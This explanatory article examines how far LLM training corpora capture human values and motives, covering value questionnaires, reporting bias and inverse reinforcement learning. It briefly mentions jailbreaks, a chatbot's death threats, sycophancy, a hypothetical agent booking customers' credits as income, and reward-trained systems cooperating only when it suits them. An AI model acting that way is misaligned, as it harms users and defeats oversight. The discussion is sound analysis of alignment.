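# How much of human values and motivation is captured in AI training data

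## What would it mean for training data to capture human values?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of text, sometimes with images, audio and video, that is far larger than any person could read. People wrote most of that text, and in it they express what they want, argue about it and tell each other how to behave. The corpus therefore holds a good deal of evidence about human values. How much it holds, and how much of that a model takes on, matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Both terms need defining first, because "values" and "capture" can each mean several things.

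### Values, preferences, norms and drives

A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or protecting, such as honesty, family or freedom. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. For example, a man who values honesty tells a cashier that she gave him too much change, and he also admits a mistake at work. Schwartz considers values to be beliefs tied to emotion. By that definition, the sentence "honesty matters" is not a value by itself, because a value requires a person who cares about it.

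A preference is narrower than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". For example, Maria can prefer tea to coffee without treating tea as a guiding principle.

Norms are a community's rules for what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. The same encyclopedia's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the example of how close to stand to someone while talking. If someone stands too close, people step back or frown. A person can keep the right distance for its own sake or only to avoid that reaction, and theories of norm psychology differ on how common each motive is.

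That difference is motivation, which makes an agent act on a goal rather than just know about it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes gives the example of Ahmed, a man in a queue. An onlooker learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that people who queue get some, but this doesn't make the onlooker join the queue unless they already like ice cream.

Some of the liking starts with innate drives, which are inborn brain mechanisms that make some things rewarding and others unpleasant. A hungry baby, for example, finds milk good without being taught to. Social instincts are innate drives concerned with other people, such as sympathy or the wish for approval. Byrnes thinks that because most people have these instincts, most onlookers learn facts from the queue and also have feelings about what they see, such as feeling sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad.

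Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, use terms from computer science to distinguish knowing from wanting. A decision draws on a "transition function", which represents how likely each action is to lead to each outcome (from the kitchen, opening the fridge leads to chocolate with probability 0.9), and a "reward function", which represents how desirable each outcome is (chocolate 10, kitchen 0). A child with a perfect transition function but an empty reward function would know where all the chocolate was but have no motivation to get it.

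Reward functions can grow, though. In one experiment that Rigoli and Lennon describe, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water sickening, but the rats still pressed a lever to get the cue alone, so the cue had become an end in itself. In another experiment, children aged three to five began to work for a plastic disc they had been indifferent to, after they watched other children receive one. People do acquire values by watching others, but the children started with a tendency to copy other people, just as the rats started with an appetite for sugar. One of the main disputes in the field is whether a model trained on text has, or needs, any counterpart to these.

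### How a model learns from text

Training corpora differ, and few developers describe theirs in detail. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Web pages make up 76.1% of the corpus, or about 3.15 billion documents. Academic documents make up another 13.6%, and mathematical web pages 2.56%.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The measure of error is the loss. For a text of three words, counting each word as one token, it is

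loss = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂)]

where p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability that the model gives the second word after seeing the first. Take the text "return lost wallets", and suppose the model gives its three words probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. With natural logarithms the three terms come to 4.6, 3.0 and 1.6, for a loss of about 9.2. If training lifts the last probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the last term drops to 0.7 and the loss to 8.3. Perfect prediction would bring it to zero.

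A model cannot predict a whole corpus perfectly, because the same beginning has many continuations. Instead, it approaches what *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls the empirical next-token distribution, which is how often each token followed that beginning in the training data. If "return lost" continues with "property" seven times in ten and with "wallets" three times, the best prediction gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The formula does not measure whether anyone got a wallet back. But most long passages occur only once, so a model cannot rely on stored counts. It has to learn regularities, and what people care about is a useful regularity for predicting what they write.

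Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, as a web page might. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers, using the same next-token loss on a much smaller and better dataset, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains. They then reinforce the kinds of answer that human or AI judges prefer, and train the model on tasks that a program can score. Byrnes sees post-training mostly as favouring some pretrained patterns over others. To illustrate, he guesses that a model might produce a difficult mathematical proof 0.1% of the time after pretraining, 1% after training on feedback and 30% after training on scored tasks, compared with one chance in 10⁵⁰ before any training. He adds that this rule of thumb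 could fail if training on scored tasks grows enough.

### Four meanings of "captured"

Suppose a passer-by finds a wallet with cash and the owner's address in it. She walks four streets out of her way to put it through the owner's letterbox. Does a training corpus capture the value she acted on?

Capturing a value could mean, first, that the data record people acting on it. If a woman returns a lost wallet and neither she nor the owner writes about it, the data probably don't record her honesty. Other people do write about lost wallets, in advice columns, novels and local news, so a corpus can record honesty in general and still miss this instance and most others like it.

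Or it could mean that a learner could recover the value from the record. Say the owner did post something: "Some kind stranger brought my wallet back!" The post fits equally well whether the woman who returned it was honest or had noticed a camera above the shop. Schwartz similarly distinguishes benevolence from conformity in his theory of values. Both promote cooperation, but benevolence supplies an internal motive, while conformity works by avoiding bad outcomes for oneself. The post doesn't show which kind of motive the woman had, so no reader could infer it from the post alone. A reader of ten thousand wallet stories would have a better chance, because in some of them there was no camera to explain the return.

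A third question is whether the model represents the value, meaning that some pattern in its internal numbers tracks it. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) took internal directions (roughly, particular combinations of those numbers) for each of Schwartz's ten values and plotted them on a plane that kept 72.5% of the variation between them. Related values clustered together, much as Schwartz's theory predicts. So a model can represent human values fairly well, but this doesn't show that it is guided by them, since a competent swindler also understands human values.

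A model that expresses a value may not act on it. Suppose a model always tells users to return a lost wallet. The same model is then used as an agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions, and is given a firm's old customer accounts and the goal of raising cash this quarter. It finds small credits that customers have forgotten. It might write to the customers or book the money as income, and its answer about the wallet doesn't show which it will do. Even in people, Schwartz (2022) holds, a value influences action when the situation makes it relevant and the person ranks it as important.

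These do not have to come in order. Post-training could give a model a firm habit of returning wallets even if its corpus had never mentioned one. The value, or something that looks like it, would then govern the model's behavior without being recorded in the corpus.

### The questionnaires, and what they can show about a machine

A common way to test a model's values is to give it a questionnaire that social scientists built for people. Three families of questionnaire are used repeatedly.

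Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, so a person can pursue both with the same acts. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others.

| Part of the circle | Values | What they aim at |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare of all people and of nature; the welfare of people close to oneself |
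| Conservation | Conformity, tradition, security | Not upsetting others or breaking their rules; inherited customs; safety and stability |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Status and control; success by society's standards |
| Openness to change | Stimulation, self-direction | Novelty and challenge; independent thought and action |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between self-enhancement and openness to change. The original study asked 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries about 56 items, according to *Whose Values?* (2025). A later version of the theory divides the circle into 19 values. Schwartz reports the same structure in samples from 67 nations, although people differ widely in which values they rank highest. One widely used questionnaire has 40 short portraits of fictional people, and respondents rate how much each portrait resembles them.

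This questionnaire is good at showing whether a model has learned how human values fit together. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, tradition or another of the ten values, and had them fill it in. The answers reproduced the human circle, with a similarity of around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. This is strong evidence that the models know how human values are structured, but they were playing roles on request, so it doesn't show that they hold those values themselves.

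Without such a prompt, the scores are a poor guide to what a model tends to write. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that eight open models assigned to each of five candidate replies to 104 real queries. Earlier work with 681 human raters had linked the replies to particular values. Two versions of the Schwartz questionnaire ranked a model's values in much the same order (an average correlation of 0.74), but either version agreed only weakly with the ranking from the replies (about 0.3). The questionnaire did predict which replies people identified with. The models' results seem to be partly explained by how obvious it is what the items test, since the models' answers became less consistent when Song and colleagues disguised the items. The measure uses a fixed set of replies, which is quite different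 from free conversation.

Moral foundations questionnaires cover right and wrong more directly. The theory behind them proposed five moral concerns found across cultures: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the original 30-item questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are to their moral thinking, such as whether some people "were treated differently from others", and how much they agree with moral statements. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor built on data from 25 populations, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality to make six foundations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the societies that supply most psychological samples.) The paper also reviews evidence that the old questionnaire does not work the same way everywhere, so raw scores from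 Iran and the United States cannot be compared directly. If a score of 4 on purity can mean different things in two human populations, it is hard to say what it means for a language model. The questionnaire can show which moral statements a model endorses and how that changes with the prompt, but not whether the model feels disgust or guilt.

The third instrument is the World Values Survey, which has used interviews with representative national samples since 1981 and covers almost 120 societies. An eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. A typical item, as *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) words it for models, is "How important is religion in your life?", with four answers from very important to not at all important. Because the human data are so broad, researchers can check which people's answers a model's answers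 resemble.

The comparison is less reliable than it looks. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 of the survey's questions to four models. With one set-up, Mistral's answers were about as close to the American average as one Western country's are to another's. When the same model always chose its most probable next word, instead of sampling among likely ones, its answers were further from the American average than Iranians' answers are. Libovický also checked how answers to different questions are related. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. National populations differ from each other by 0.64 to 0.95 on a measure of such patterns, but the version of Mistral that closely matched average American answers differed from Americans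 by 1.62.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared the spread between models with the noise in each model's answers from random sampling and from rewording the prompt. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative could move a model about as far on a map of world cultures as the distance between two countries. A survey score can therefore support a broad statement about which populations a model resembles, but not a precise one.

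Another limit of all three instruments is that they collect only statements, which may not match behaviour. To see whether the problem came from using questionnaires designed for humans, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote one about habits that language models have, such as refusing too readily. The models' self-descriptions still barely tracked how human raters judged their behaviour (a correlation of 0.09). Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found a stronger link when they asked 11 models about their intentions in a specific task and then set the task in the same conversation. Across three tasks, the correlation was 0.40, within the human range. Questions about broad personality traits predicted nothing. When the questions and the task were in separate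 conversations, the link between stated intentions and behaviour often failed, and it collapsed for sycophancy, the habit of going along with other people's opinions.

### Situations nobody wrote about

Whether a value governs a model or the model merely reproduces what decent people write may matter little in situations that people have already described, because both would usually lead to the same act. But developers now give models jobs that have no close precedent in the corpus, where a model's behaviour depends on how it extends what it learned. Byrnes warns that a model may not do this as a person would. He points to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards, and to the death threats that an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made. A lot of training text is also fiction, in which characters behave worse than real people do.

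He nonetheless thinks that the models of 2025 were mostly nice, and he attributes this to imitation, because a model that learns from human text picks up human-like desires along with human-like behaviour. He worries more about systems that learn mainly from reward. Such a system may cooperate in the 95% of situations where cooperating serves its goals, but he sees no reason to expect it to cooperate in the other 5%. A questionnaire is badly suited to finding those cases in advance, since every item describes a situation that somebody has written about.

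## What do people leave out when they write?

A training corpus contains what people chose to write down, and they write about some things far more readily than others. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the resulting mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Pretraining pushes a model to match its corpus, so a model that treated frequencies in the corpus as real-world frequencies would misrepresent how people usually behave.

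People leave things out mainly because their readers already know them. The philosopher Paul Grice called this the maxim of quantity, by which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. For example, a writer would mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) adds that people also dwell on what matters to them, even when it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed and people killed, but rarely the number of chipmunks killed.

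Both pressures can go into one rough formula:

mentions of x ∝ (how often x happens) × (chance that someone reports it)

How often an event appears in text depends on how often it happens multiplied by how likely people are to report it. Someone who has only the text can't tell a common event that people rarely report from a rare event that people report every time.

### Murders, hugs and plane crashes

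Gordon and Van Durme asked whether a program that collects common knowledge from text can treat more frequent claims as more likely. They used Google's counts of word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, and looked up words for things whose real frequency is roughly known. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" only 23,997 times. Heads were mentioned over a thousand times as often as gallbladders, though nearly everyone has both.

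Separating the two factors in the formula requires a count of the events from a source other than the text. Gordon and Van Durme had such counts for traffic accidents. The FBI's *Crime in the U.S. 2006* (2007) gives 17,034 murders, and its figures for violent crime imply a population of about 299 million. There is no official count of hugs, so the last row below assumes that each American gives one a week.

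| Event (United States, 2006) | Number of events | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |
| Murder | 17,034 | 2,843,529 | about 167 |
| Motorcycle crash | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Car crash | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Hug | 15.6 billion (assumed) | 610,040 | about 0.00004 |

The last column stands in for the chance that an event gets reported. It can exceed 1 because people write about the same murder many times. By these figures, a murder gets about 4 million times as many mentions as a hug. This ratio is very rough, since the web text also covers other countries, earlier years and fiction. But the conclusion hardly depends on the assumed number of hugs, because the two rates would be equal only if there were about ten hugs a day in the whole United States.

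Some of this distortion helps reveal what people value. People write so much about murder partly because they care about human life, and the forest-fire report shows that the writer cares more about people than about chipmunks. How likely people are to report an event is therefore a clue to what they want to protect. It is a poor clue to what they value but take for granted, such as being able to leave a coat on a chair and find it there later.

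Gordon and Van Durme also list knowledge that hardly anyone states because it is inborn or learned before children can talk. Most of their examples concern physical objects, but one is that people do things for reasons, such as getting food or avoiding suffering. So some of the most basic facts about motivation are among the least likely to appear in writing.

### Kindness goes unremarked

People probably leave everyday decency in general out of their writing, as they do hugs. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* examined video recordings of people in eight cultures on five continents asking for small favours, such as passing a utensil. People asked very often and usually got what they wanted. When someone declined, they normally gave a reason. A related comparison of eight languages, *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression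 of gratitude*, found that people rarely said thank you for such help, though English and Italian speakers did so slightly more often.

So people often say nothing when a favour is granted, but they explain a refusal. These studies recorded speech, so applying them to writing is an inference, but it seems a safe one, since few people write about small favours like being passed a spoon. Trust and habit should be under-recorded for the same reason. A parent who leaves a child with a neighbour every Tuesday has no reason to post about it until the neighbour isn't there one week.

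Crime, by contrast, is overreported. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with the share of articles that mentioned each one in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of those deaths but got 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people, the ratio was over 18,000. The three outlets differed much less from one another than from the death statistics, so mixing outlets with different politics would do little to correct this. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compared a fan-made catalogue of film deaths with official statistics and found that films greatly overrepresent suicides and somewhat overrepresent accidents.

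However, most of a corpus isn't news or film. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, measured conflict in about 13 million short passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens. They trained a small model to score how central conflict was to each passage, from 1 to 5, and checked its scores against human ones. The average was close to 1, even though their sample deliberately favoured storytelling. A typical web page has no characters who could be in conflict. Scores were high for Reddit posts and Project Gutenberg books, and low for Wikipedia.

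Passages where more happened also tended to have more conflict, with a correlation of roughly 0.5. This correlation matters more than the low average, because a model has to learn how people treat each other largely from passages where people do something. Passages also tended to score near the bottom of the scale for how central a character's thoughts and motivations were, so most of the text contains little about why anyone acted.

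Everyday vocabulary, by contrast, leans positive. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds and colleagues (2015) asked native speakers of ten languages to rate how happy common words seemed, and found a positive lean in all ten. This is compatible with the excess of crime in text, because a report of a murder can be full of pleasant words like "family", "home" and "friend". A model could therefore pick up a cheerful tone from its corpus and still overestimate how often people kill each other.

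It is less clear whether models also take on the habits of stories. Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Storyteller in the Model* that training on human writing draws models towards heroes, underdogs and plots that build tension and then resolve it, and that the effect grows over long conversations. They review other studies and report no experiment of their own. In one of those studies, models played virtuous characters well but did worse the more villainous the character was, replacing subtle malice with plain aggression. The researchers who ran it mainly blamed safety training. Rigby and colleagues trace the pattern further back, to a corpus in which kind characters predominate. That is hard to reconcile with a corpus that over-describes cruelty, though a story can describe a lot of cruelty and still have a kind hero.

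Rigby and colleagues concede that post-training changes models so much that such a habit is hard to trace to the corpus. The villain result could therefore come from either the corpus or post-training. A better test would be to train models on corpora with different amounts of storytelling and compare them. Johnson and colleagues suggest this kind of experiment as future work.

### How a reader can recover the obvious

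The best reply is that people reveal what they take for granted while talking about something else. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Both my legs hurt", which presupposes that the speaker has two legs. People also reveal their expectations when they mention exceptions to them. "I hadn't slept in days" is only worth saying if people normally sleep every day, and "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that people in crashes are often hurt.

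Complaints can reveal values that people don't state. Someone who complains that a friend broke a promise assumes that friends should keep their promises. A reader of ten thousand such complaints would learn the rule without reading about a single kept promise. But the reader wouldn't learn how often people do so, because the complaints cover only broken promises.

Early language models made little use of such clues. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared three models with American statistics on how often people do various things in a lifetime. The models gave better estimates than raw word counts for some common actions, such as eating, but they exaggerated rare events, such as dying, even more than the text did. Overall, the models' estimates were less accurate than the word counts. Shwartz and Choi also tested whether adding sentences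 about broken expectations would help models choose the likelier cause or effect of an event. Four of the five models did slightly worse with the added sentences, apparently because they gave too little weight to the word "not".

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books, because writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. They also asked people to rate the colours of 521 common objects and compared the ratings with language models' predictions. The predictions were closer to the word counts than to the ratings.

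A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with larger models. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books gives the right answer 44% of the time. The largest version of GPT-3 reached 82% after seeing five examples, while the smallest got 20%. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to human judgements but stopped moving closer to the word counts from books. Liu and colleagues could not say why. The large models may have remembered longer passages that describe the objects, or learned that a phrase like "most bananas" goes with the typical colour.

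These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. They still show that a model can learn a fact from text even when most of the direct mentions are misleading.

Newer tests show that this doesn't happen automatically. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) gave 35 base models pairs of sentences, one describing an unlikely event and the other an impossible one. In one of the hardest pairs, a car got a parking ticket either from an explorer, which is unlikely, or from a brake, which is impossible but more closely related to cars. No model did better than chance on the hardest pairs, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. The models seem to have relied on how closely the words were related. An assistant would probably answer correctly if asked directly, but the test shows what training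 on next-word prediction had favoured.

An earlier paper, *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022), tested something closer to social knowledge. Five models almost always rated "The teacher bought the laptop" as more likely than "The laptop bought the teacher". They less reliably rated "The nanny tutored the boy" as more likely than "The boy tutored the nanny". Both of those events are possible, and only knowledge of what nannies and boys usually do favours the first.

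The clearest recent failure comes from models that learn from captioned images. People who post a photo write "at the game today!" and don't mention that 37 people are standing behind a field. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one web-scale collection describe where things are relative to each other. Across 32 versions of a model that matches images to captions, spatial reasoning stayed near chance even with more data and larger models. Asking for the missing information did help. When people were asked to mention what was absent from a picture, 52 of 100 captions did so, compared with 2 under the instructions for a standard dataset.

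Kamath and colleagues also suggest why colour may be an easy case. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other, but "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Kindness is probably more like "before", since lending a ladder and keeping quiet about a friend's mistake have little in common on the surface. This is only an analogy, and the image models learned in a different way from language models. Some commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on the same spatial test, but their developers don't disclose the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or better captions explains the scores.

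### Recovering social facts

There is now good evidence that AI models can recover social norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 555 scenarios that combined a behaviour with a place, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the models had to predict each scenario's average rating. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average than any single participant's ratings. When the predictions were rounded to whole numbers, which participants had to use, Gemini 2.5 Pro's were closer than the ratings of 98.7% of participants, GPT-5's than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4's than 96.0%.

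The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they were predicting the average rating while the participants were giving their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues attribute the result to learning from text alone, but the models had also been post-trained as assistants, which may have contributed. The norms were also American, and English text covers those unusually well. Even so, the models' predictions accounted for between 82% and 91% of the variation in the average ratings, which would be hard to explain if the training text left out most of what people take for granted about manners.

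The remaining errors look a lot like reporting bias. All four models rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did; GPT-4.5 predicted 7.4, while the human average was 4.6. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films often show couples kissing in cinemas but rarely show the annoyed people sitting behind them. Three of the models also rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because they interpreted "reading" as reading a novel. People regularly read hymns and prayers in church, but they have little reason to write about it.

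These results concern what people approve of. Nobody seems to have run a similar test of whether current models can estimate how often people actually do things, such as keeping a promise or helping a stranger. The closest is Shwartz and Choi's comparison, which used models from 2018 and 2019. A model can learn what people approve of without learning how often they do it. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an assistant whether to let regular customers pay at the end of the month. The assistant has surely learned that people ought to pay their debts. Good advice also requires a fair idea of how many people do, and most of the training text on the subject was probably written about people who didn't pay.

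## Can motives be worked out from what people say and do?

A customer who pays late may be short of money, forgetful or dishonest, and the shopkeeper's account book looks the same in each case. To find out which, the shopkeeper can ask the customer why, or watch how they behave at other times. A training corpus contains both people's explanations and accounts of their behavior, but each kind of evidence has a weakness that more text does not necessarily fix.

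### What people say about their reasons

People constantly write about why they took a job, left a partner or voted for somebody. These explanations can be wrong even when they are sincere. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

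In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the word pair raised the frequency of the associated answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using a theory about what usually causes what, which they share with those around them, rather than by observing the actual causes. The theory is often right, but an outsider could have given the same explanation. If so, a corpus contains the same theory many times over. Nisbett and Wilson review experiments in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. The participants denied that the bystanders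 had influenced them, and people who only heard the experiments described also predicted no influence. A model that learned from a million such accounts would still get the wrong answer, because the accounts share the same error.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested a more ordinary kind of decision. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then rated how much each feature had counted. The researchers compared these ratings with the true weights, which they estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when people chose between films. A group of 147 decision scientists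 had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Observers paid for accuracy saw the same choices but guessed the weights less well, so the people who made the choices seem to know something that an observer does not.

The two sets of results are compatible. The home-hunters had every relevant feature in front of them, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose. People buying stockings, by contrast, don't think of "on the right" as a feature. People seem to know roughly how much weight they gave to the considerations they had in mind, but to miss influences they didn't think of as considerations. This is fairly encouraging for a reader who wants to learn people's values, because values are usually considerations that people have in mind.

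Another difficulty with the detergent experiment is that some of the students would have said "Tide" anyway, so it can't show that any one student's explanation was false. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that can show this for individuals. The experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they mentioned later. After most of the other swaps, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident,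 detailed and emotional as the genuine ones.

Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness, but many participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), a computer swapped the photographs that 41 people had chosen. Only 10 said something at the first swap, but 31 could identify it afterwards. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others took the swaps to be part of the experiment. In a second experiment, which used faces, people later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not mentioned, so some of the original effect may be real.

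The findings of Grassi and colleagues support the reliability of people's self-knowledge more than that of the written record. Ten participants in their first experiment never mentioned a swap, but eight of them said that they had given reasons for the picture they had not chosen. Those eight knew that the reasons they gave were not their real ones, but anyone reading a transcript would take them as real.

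*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argues that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people construct reasons afterwards, mainly to persuade others. Haidt compares someone justifying a moral judgement to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. In his best-known example, a brother and sister, both college students, have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn this at once and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional harm, which the story rules out, and many end up saying that they just know it is wrong. Haidt presented his theory as a plausible alternative to the view that reasoning comes first, not as an established fact.

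In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015), participants did have reasons for condemning the siblings. Many did not believe the story's claim that the siblings' relationship would be unharmed. Others thought that breaking an established moral norm was wrong even if nobody got hurt. Only 14 of 53 participants both believed that there was no harm and thought that harmless acts were acceptable. After follow-up interviews, just one of those 14 still condemned the siblings without being able to justify it. On this account, earlier interviewers recorded people as having no reasons after ruling out the reasons they really had.

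Experiments have also tested whether people's reasons affect their moral judgements. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, quotes a study in which a distracting task didn't change people's judgements but made them fail to justify those judgements more often. This favours Haidt. But the news site PsyPost reports three experiments in which people who had to think about their reasons judged differently from people who had to rely on intuition. So reasoning can change a judgement, even if it often comes afterwards. Royzman and colleagues also allow that people may infer that an act is harmful because they already judge it wrong. In that case, "they will regret it" is a sincere belief, but it did not produce the judgement. The moral arguments in a corpus are better evidence of which reasons people accept from each other than of what led them to their judgements.

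### The lost wallets

If people explain behaviour with shared theories, it matters how good those theories are. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested one of them with more than 17,000 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each wallet was clear plastic, so its contents were visible (Scientific American). It held a key, a grocery list in the local language, three business cards and either no money or the local equivalent of $13.45. Members of the team handed the wallets in at places like banks and hotels, pretending to have found them, and waited to see whether the staff contacted the owner.

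Staff reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries, according to the University of Michigan. The team also tried a larger sum in a few countries, and there staff reported 72% of the wallets. (This figure isn't strictly comparable with the two worldwide averages.)

Neither professional economists nor members of the public predicted this. According to the University of Zurich, many in both groups expected staff to be less likely to return wallets containing large sums. Like the people who judged the bystander experiments, they shared the same mistake. A model that learned about human honesty from what people wrote before 2019 would probably have picked up the same cynical theory.

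Maréchal's explanation is that people don't want to see themselves as thieves, and keeping a fuller wallet feels more like theft. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* reports that fewer people got in touch when the researchers removed the key from the wallet. A key is worthless to anyone but its owner, so the staff seem to have cared about the owner too.

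The researchers could separate these motives because they changed only one item at a time. Stories about lost wallets rarely allow such a comparison because they differ in many ways at once. But the researchers gave every wallet to someone at work, who may have thought about the employer's rules or a watching colleague, so the results don't show what a passer-by would do with a wallet on the pavement.

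### From behaviour back to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the computer science term for working out goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the system learns which actions score well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

To do this, the method needs an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. A common one is that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip:

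probability of an action ∝ exp(value of the action)

Suppose returning a wallet is worth 2 to a woman and keeping it is worth 0. Under the formula, she returns it with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 88% of the time. From data showing that she returns 88% of wallets, a learner can run the calculation backwards to infer that returning one is worth 2 more to her than keeping it.

The method fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If a man wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette every evening, the method concludes that he would rather smoke than stop. The learner could instead try to work out the man's weaknesses along with his goals, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both.

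They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and biases. What an observer sees is only the product of the two, the behaviour p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner connects them. Here are three ways to explain a woman who returns a wallet:

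| Explanation | Reward for returning | Reward for keeping | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and wants to return it | 1 | −1 | Picks the highest reward | Returns it |
| She is anti-rational and wants to keep it | −1 | 1 | Picks the lowest reward | Returns it |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Returns wallets whatever the reward | Returns it |

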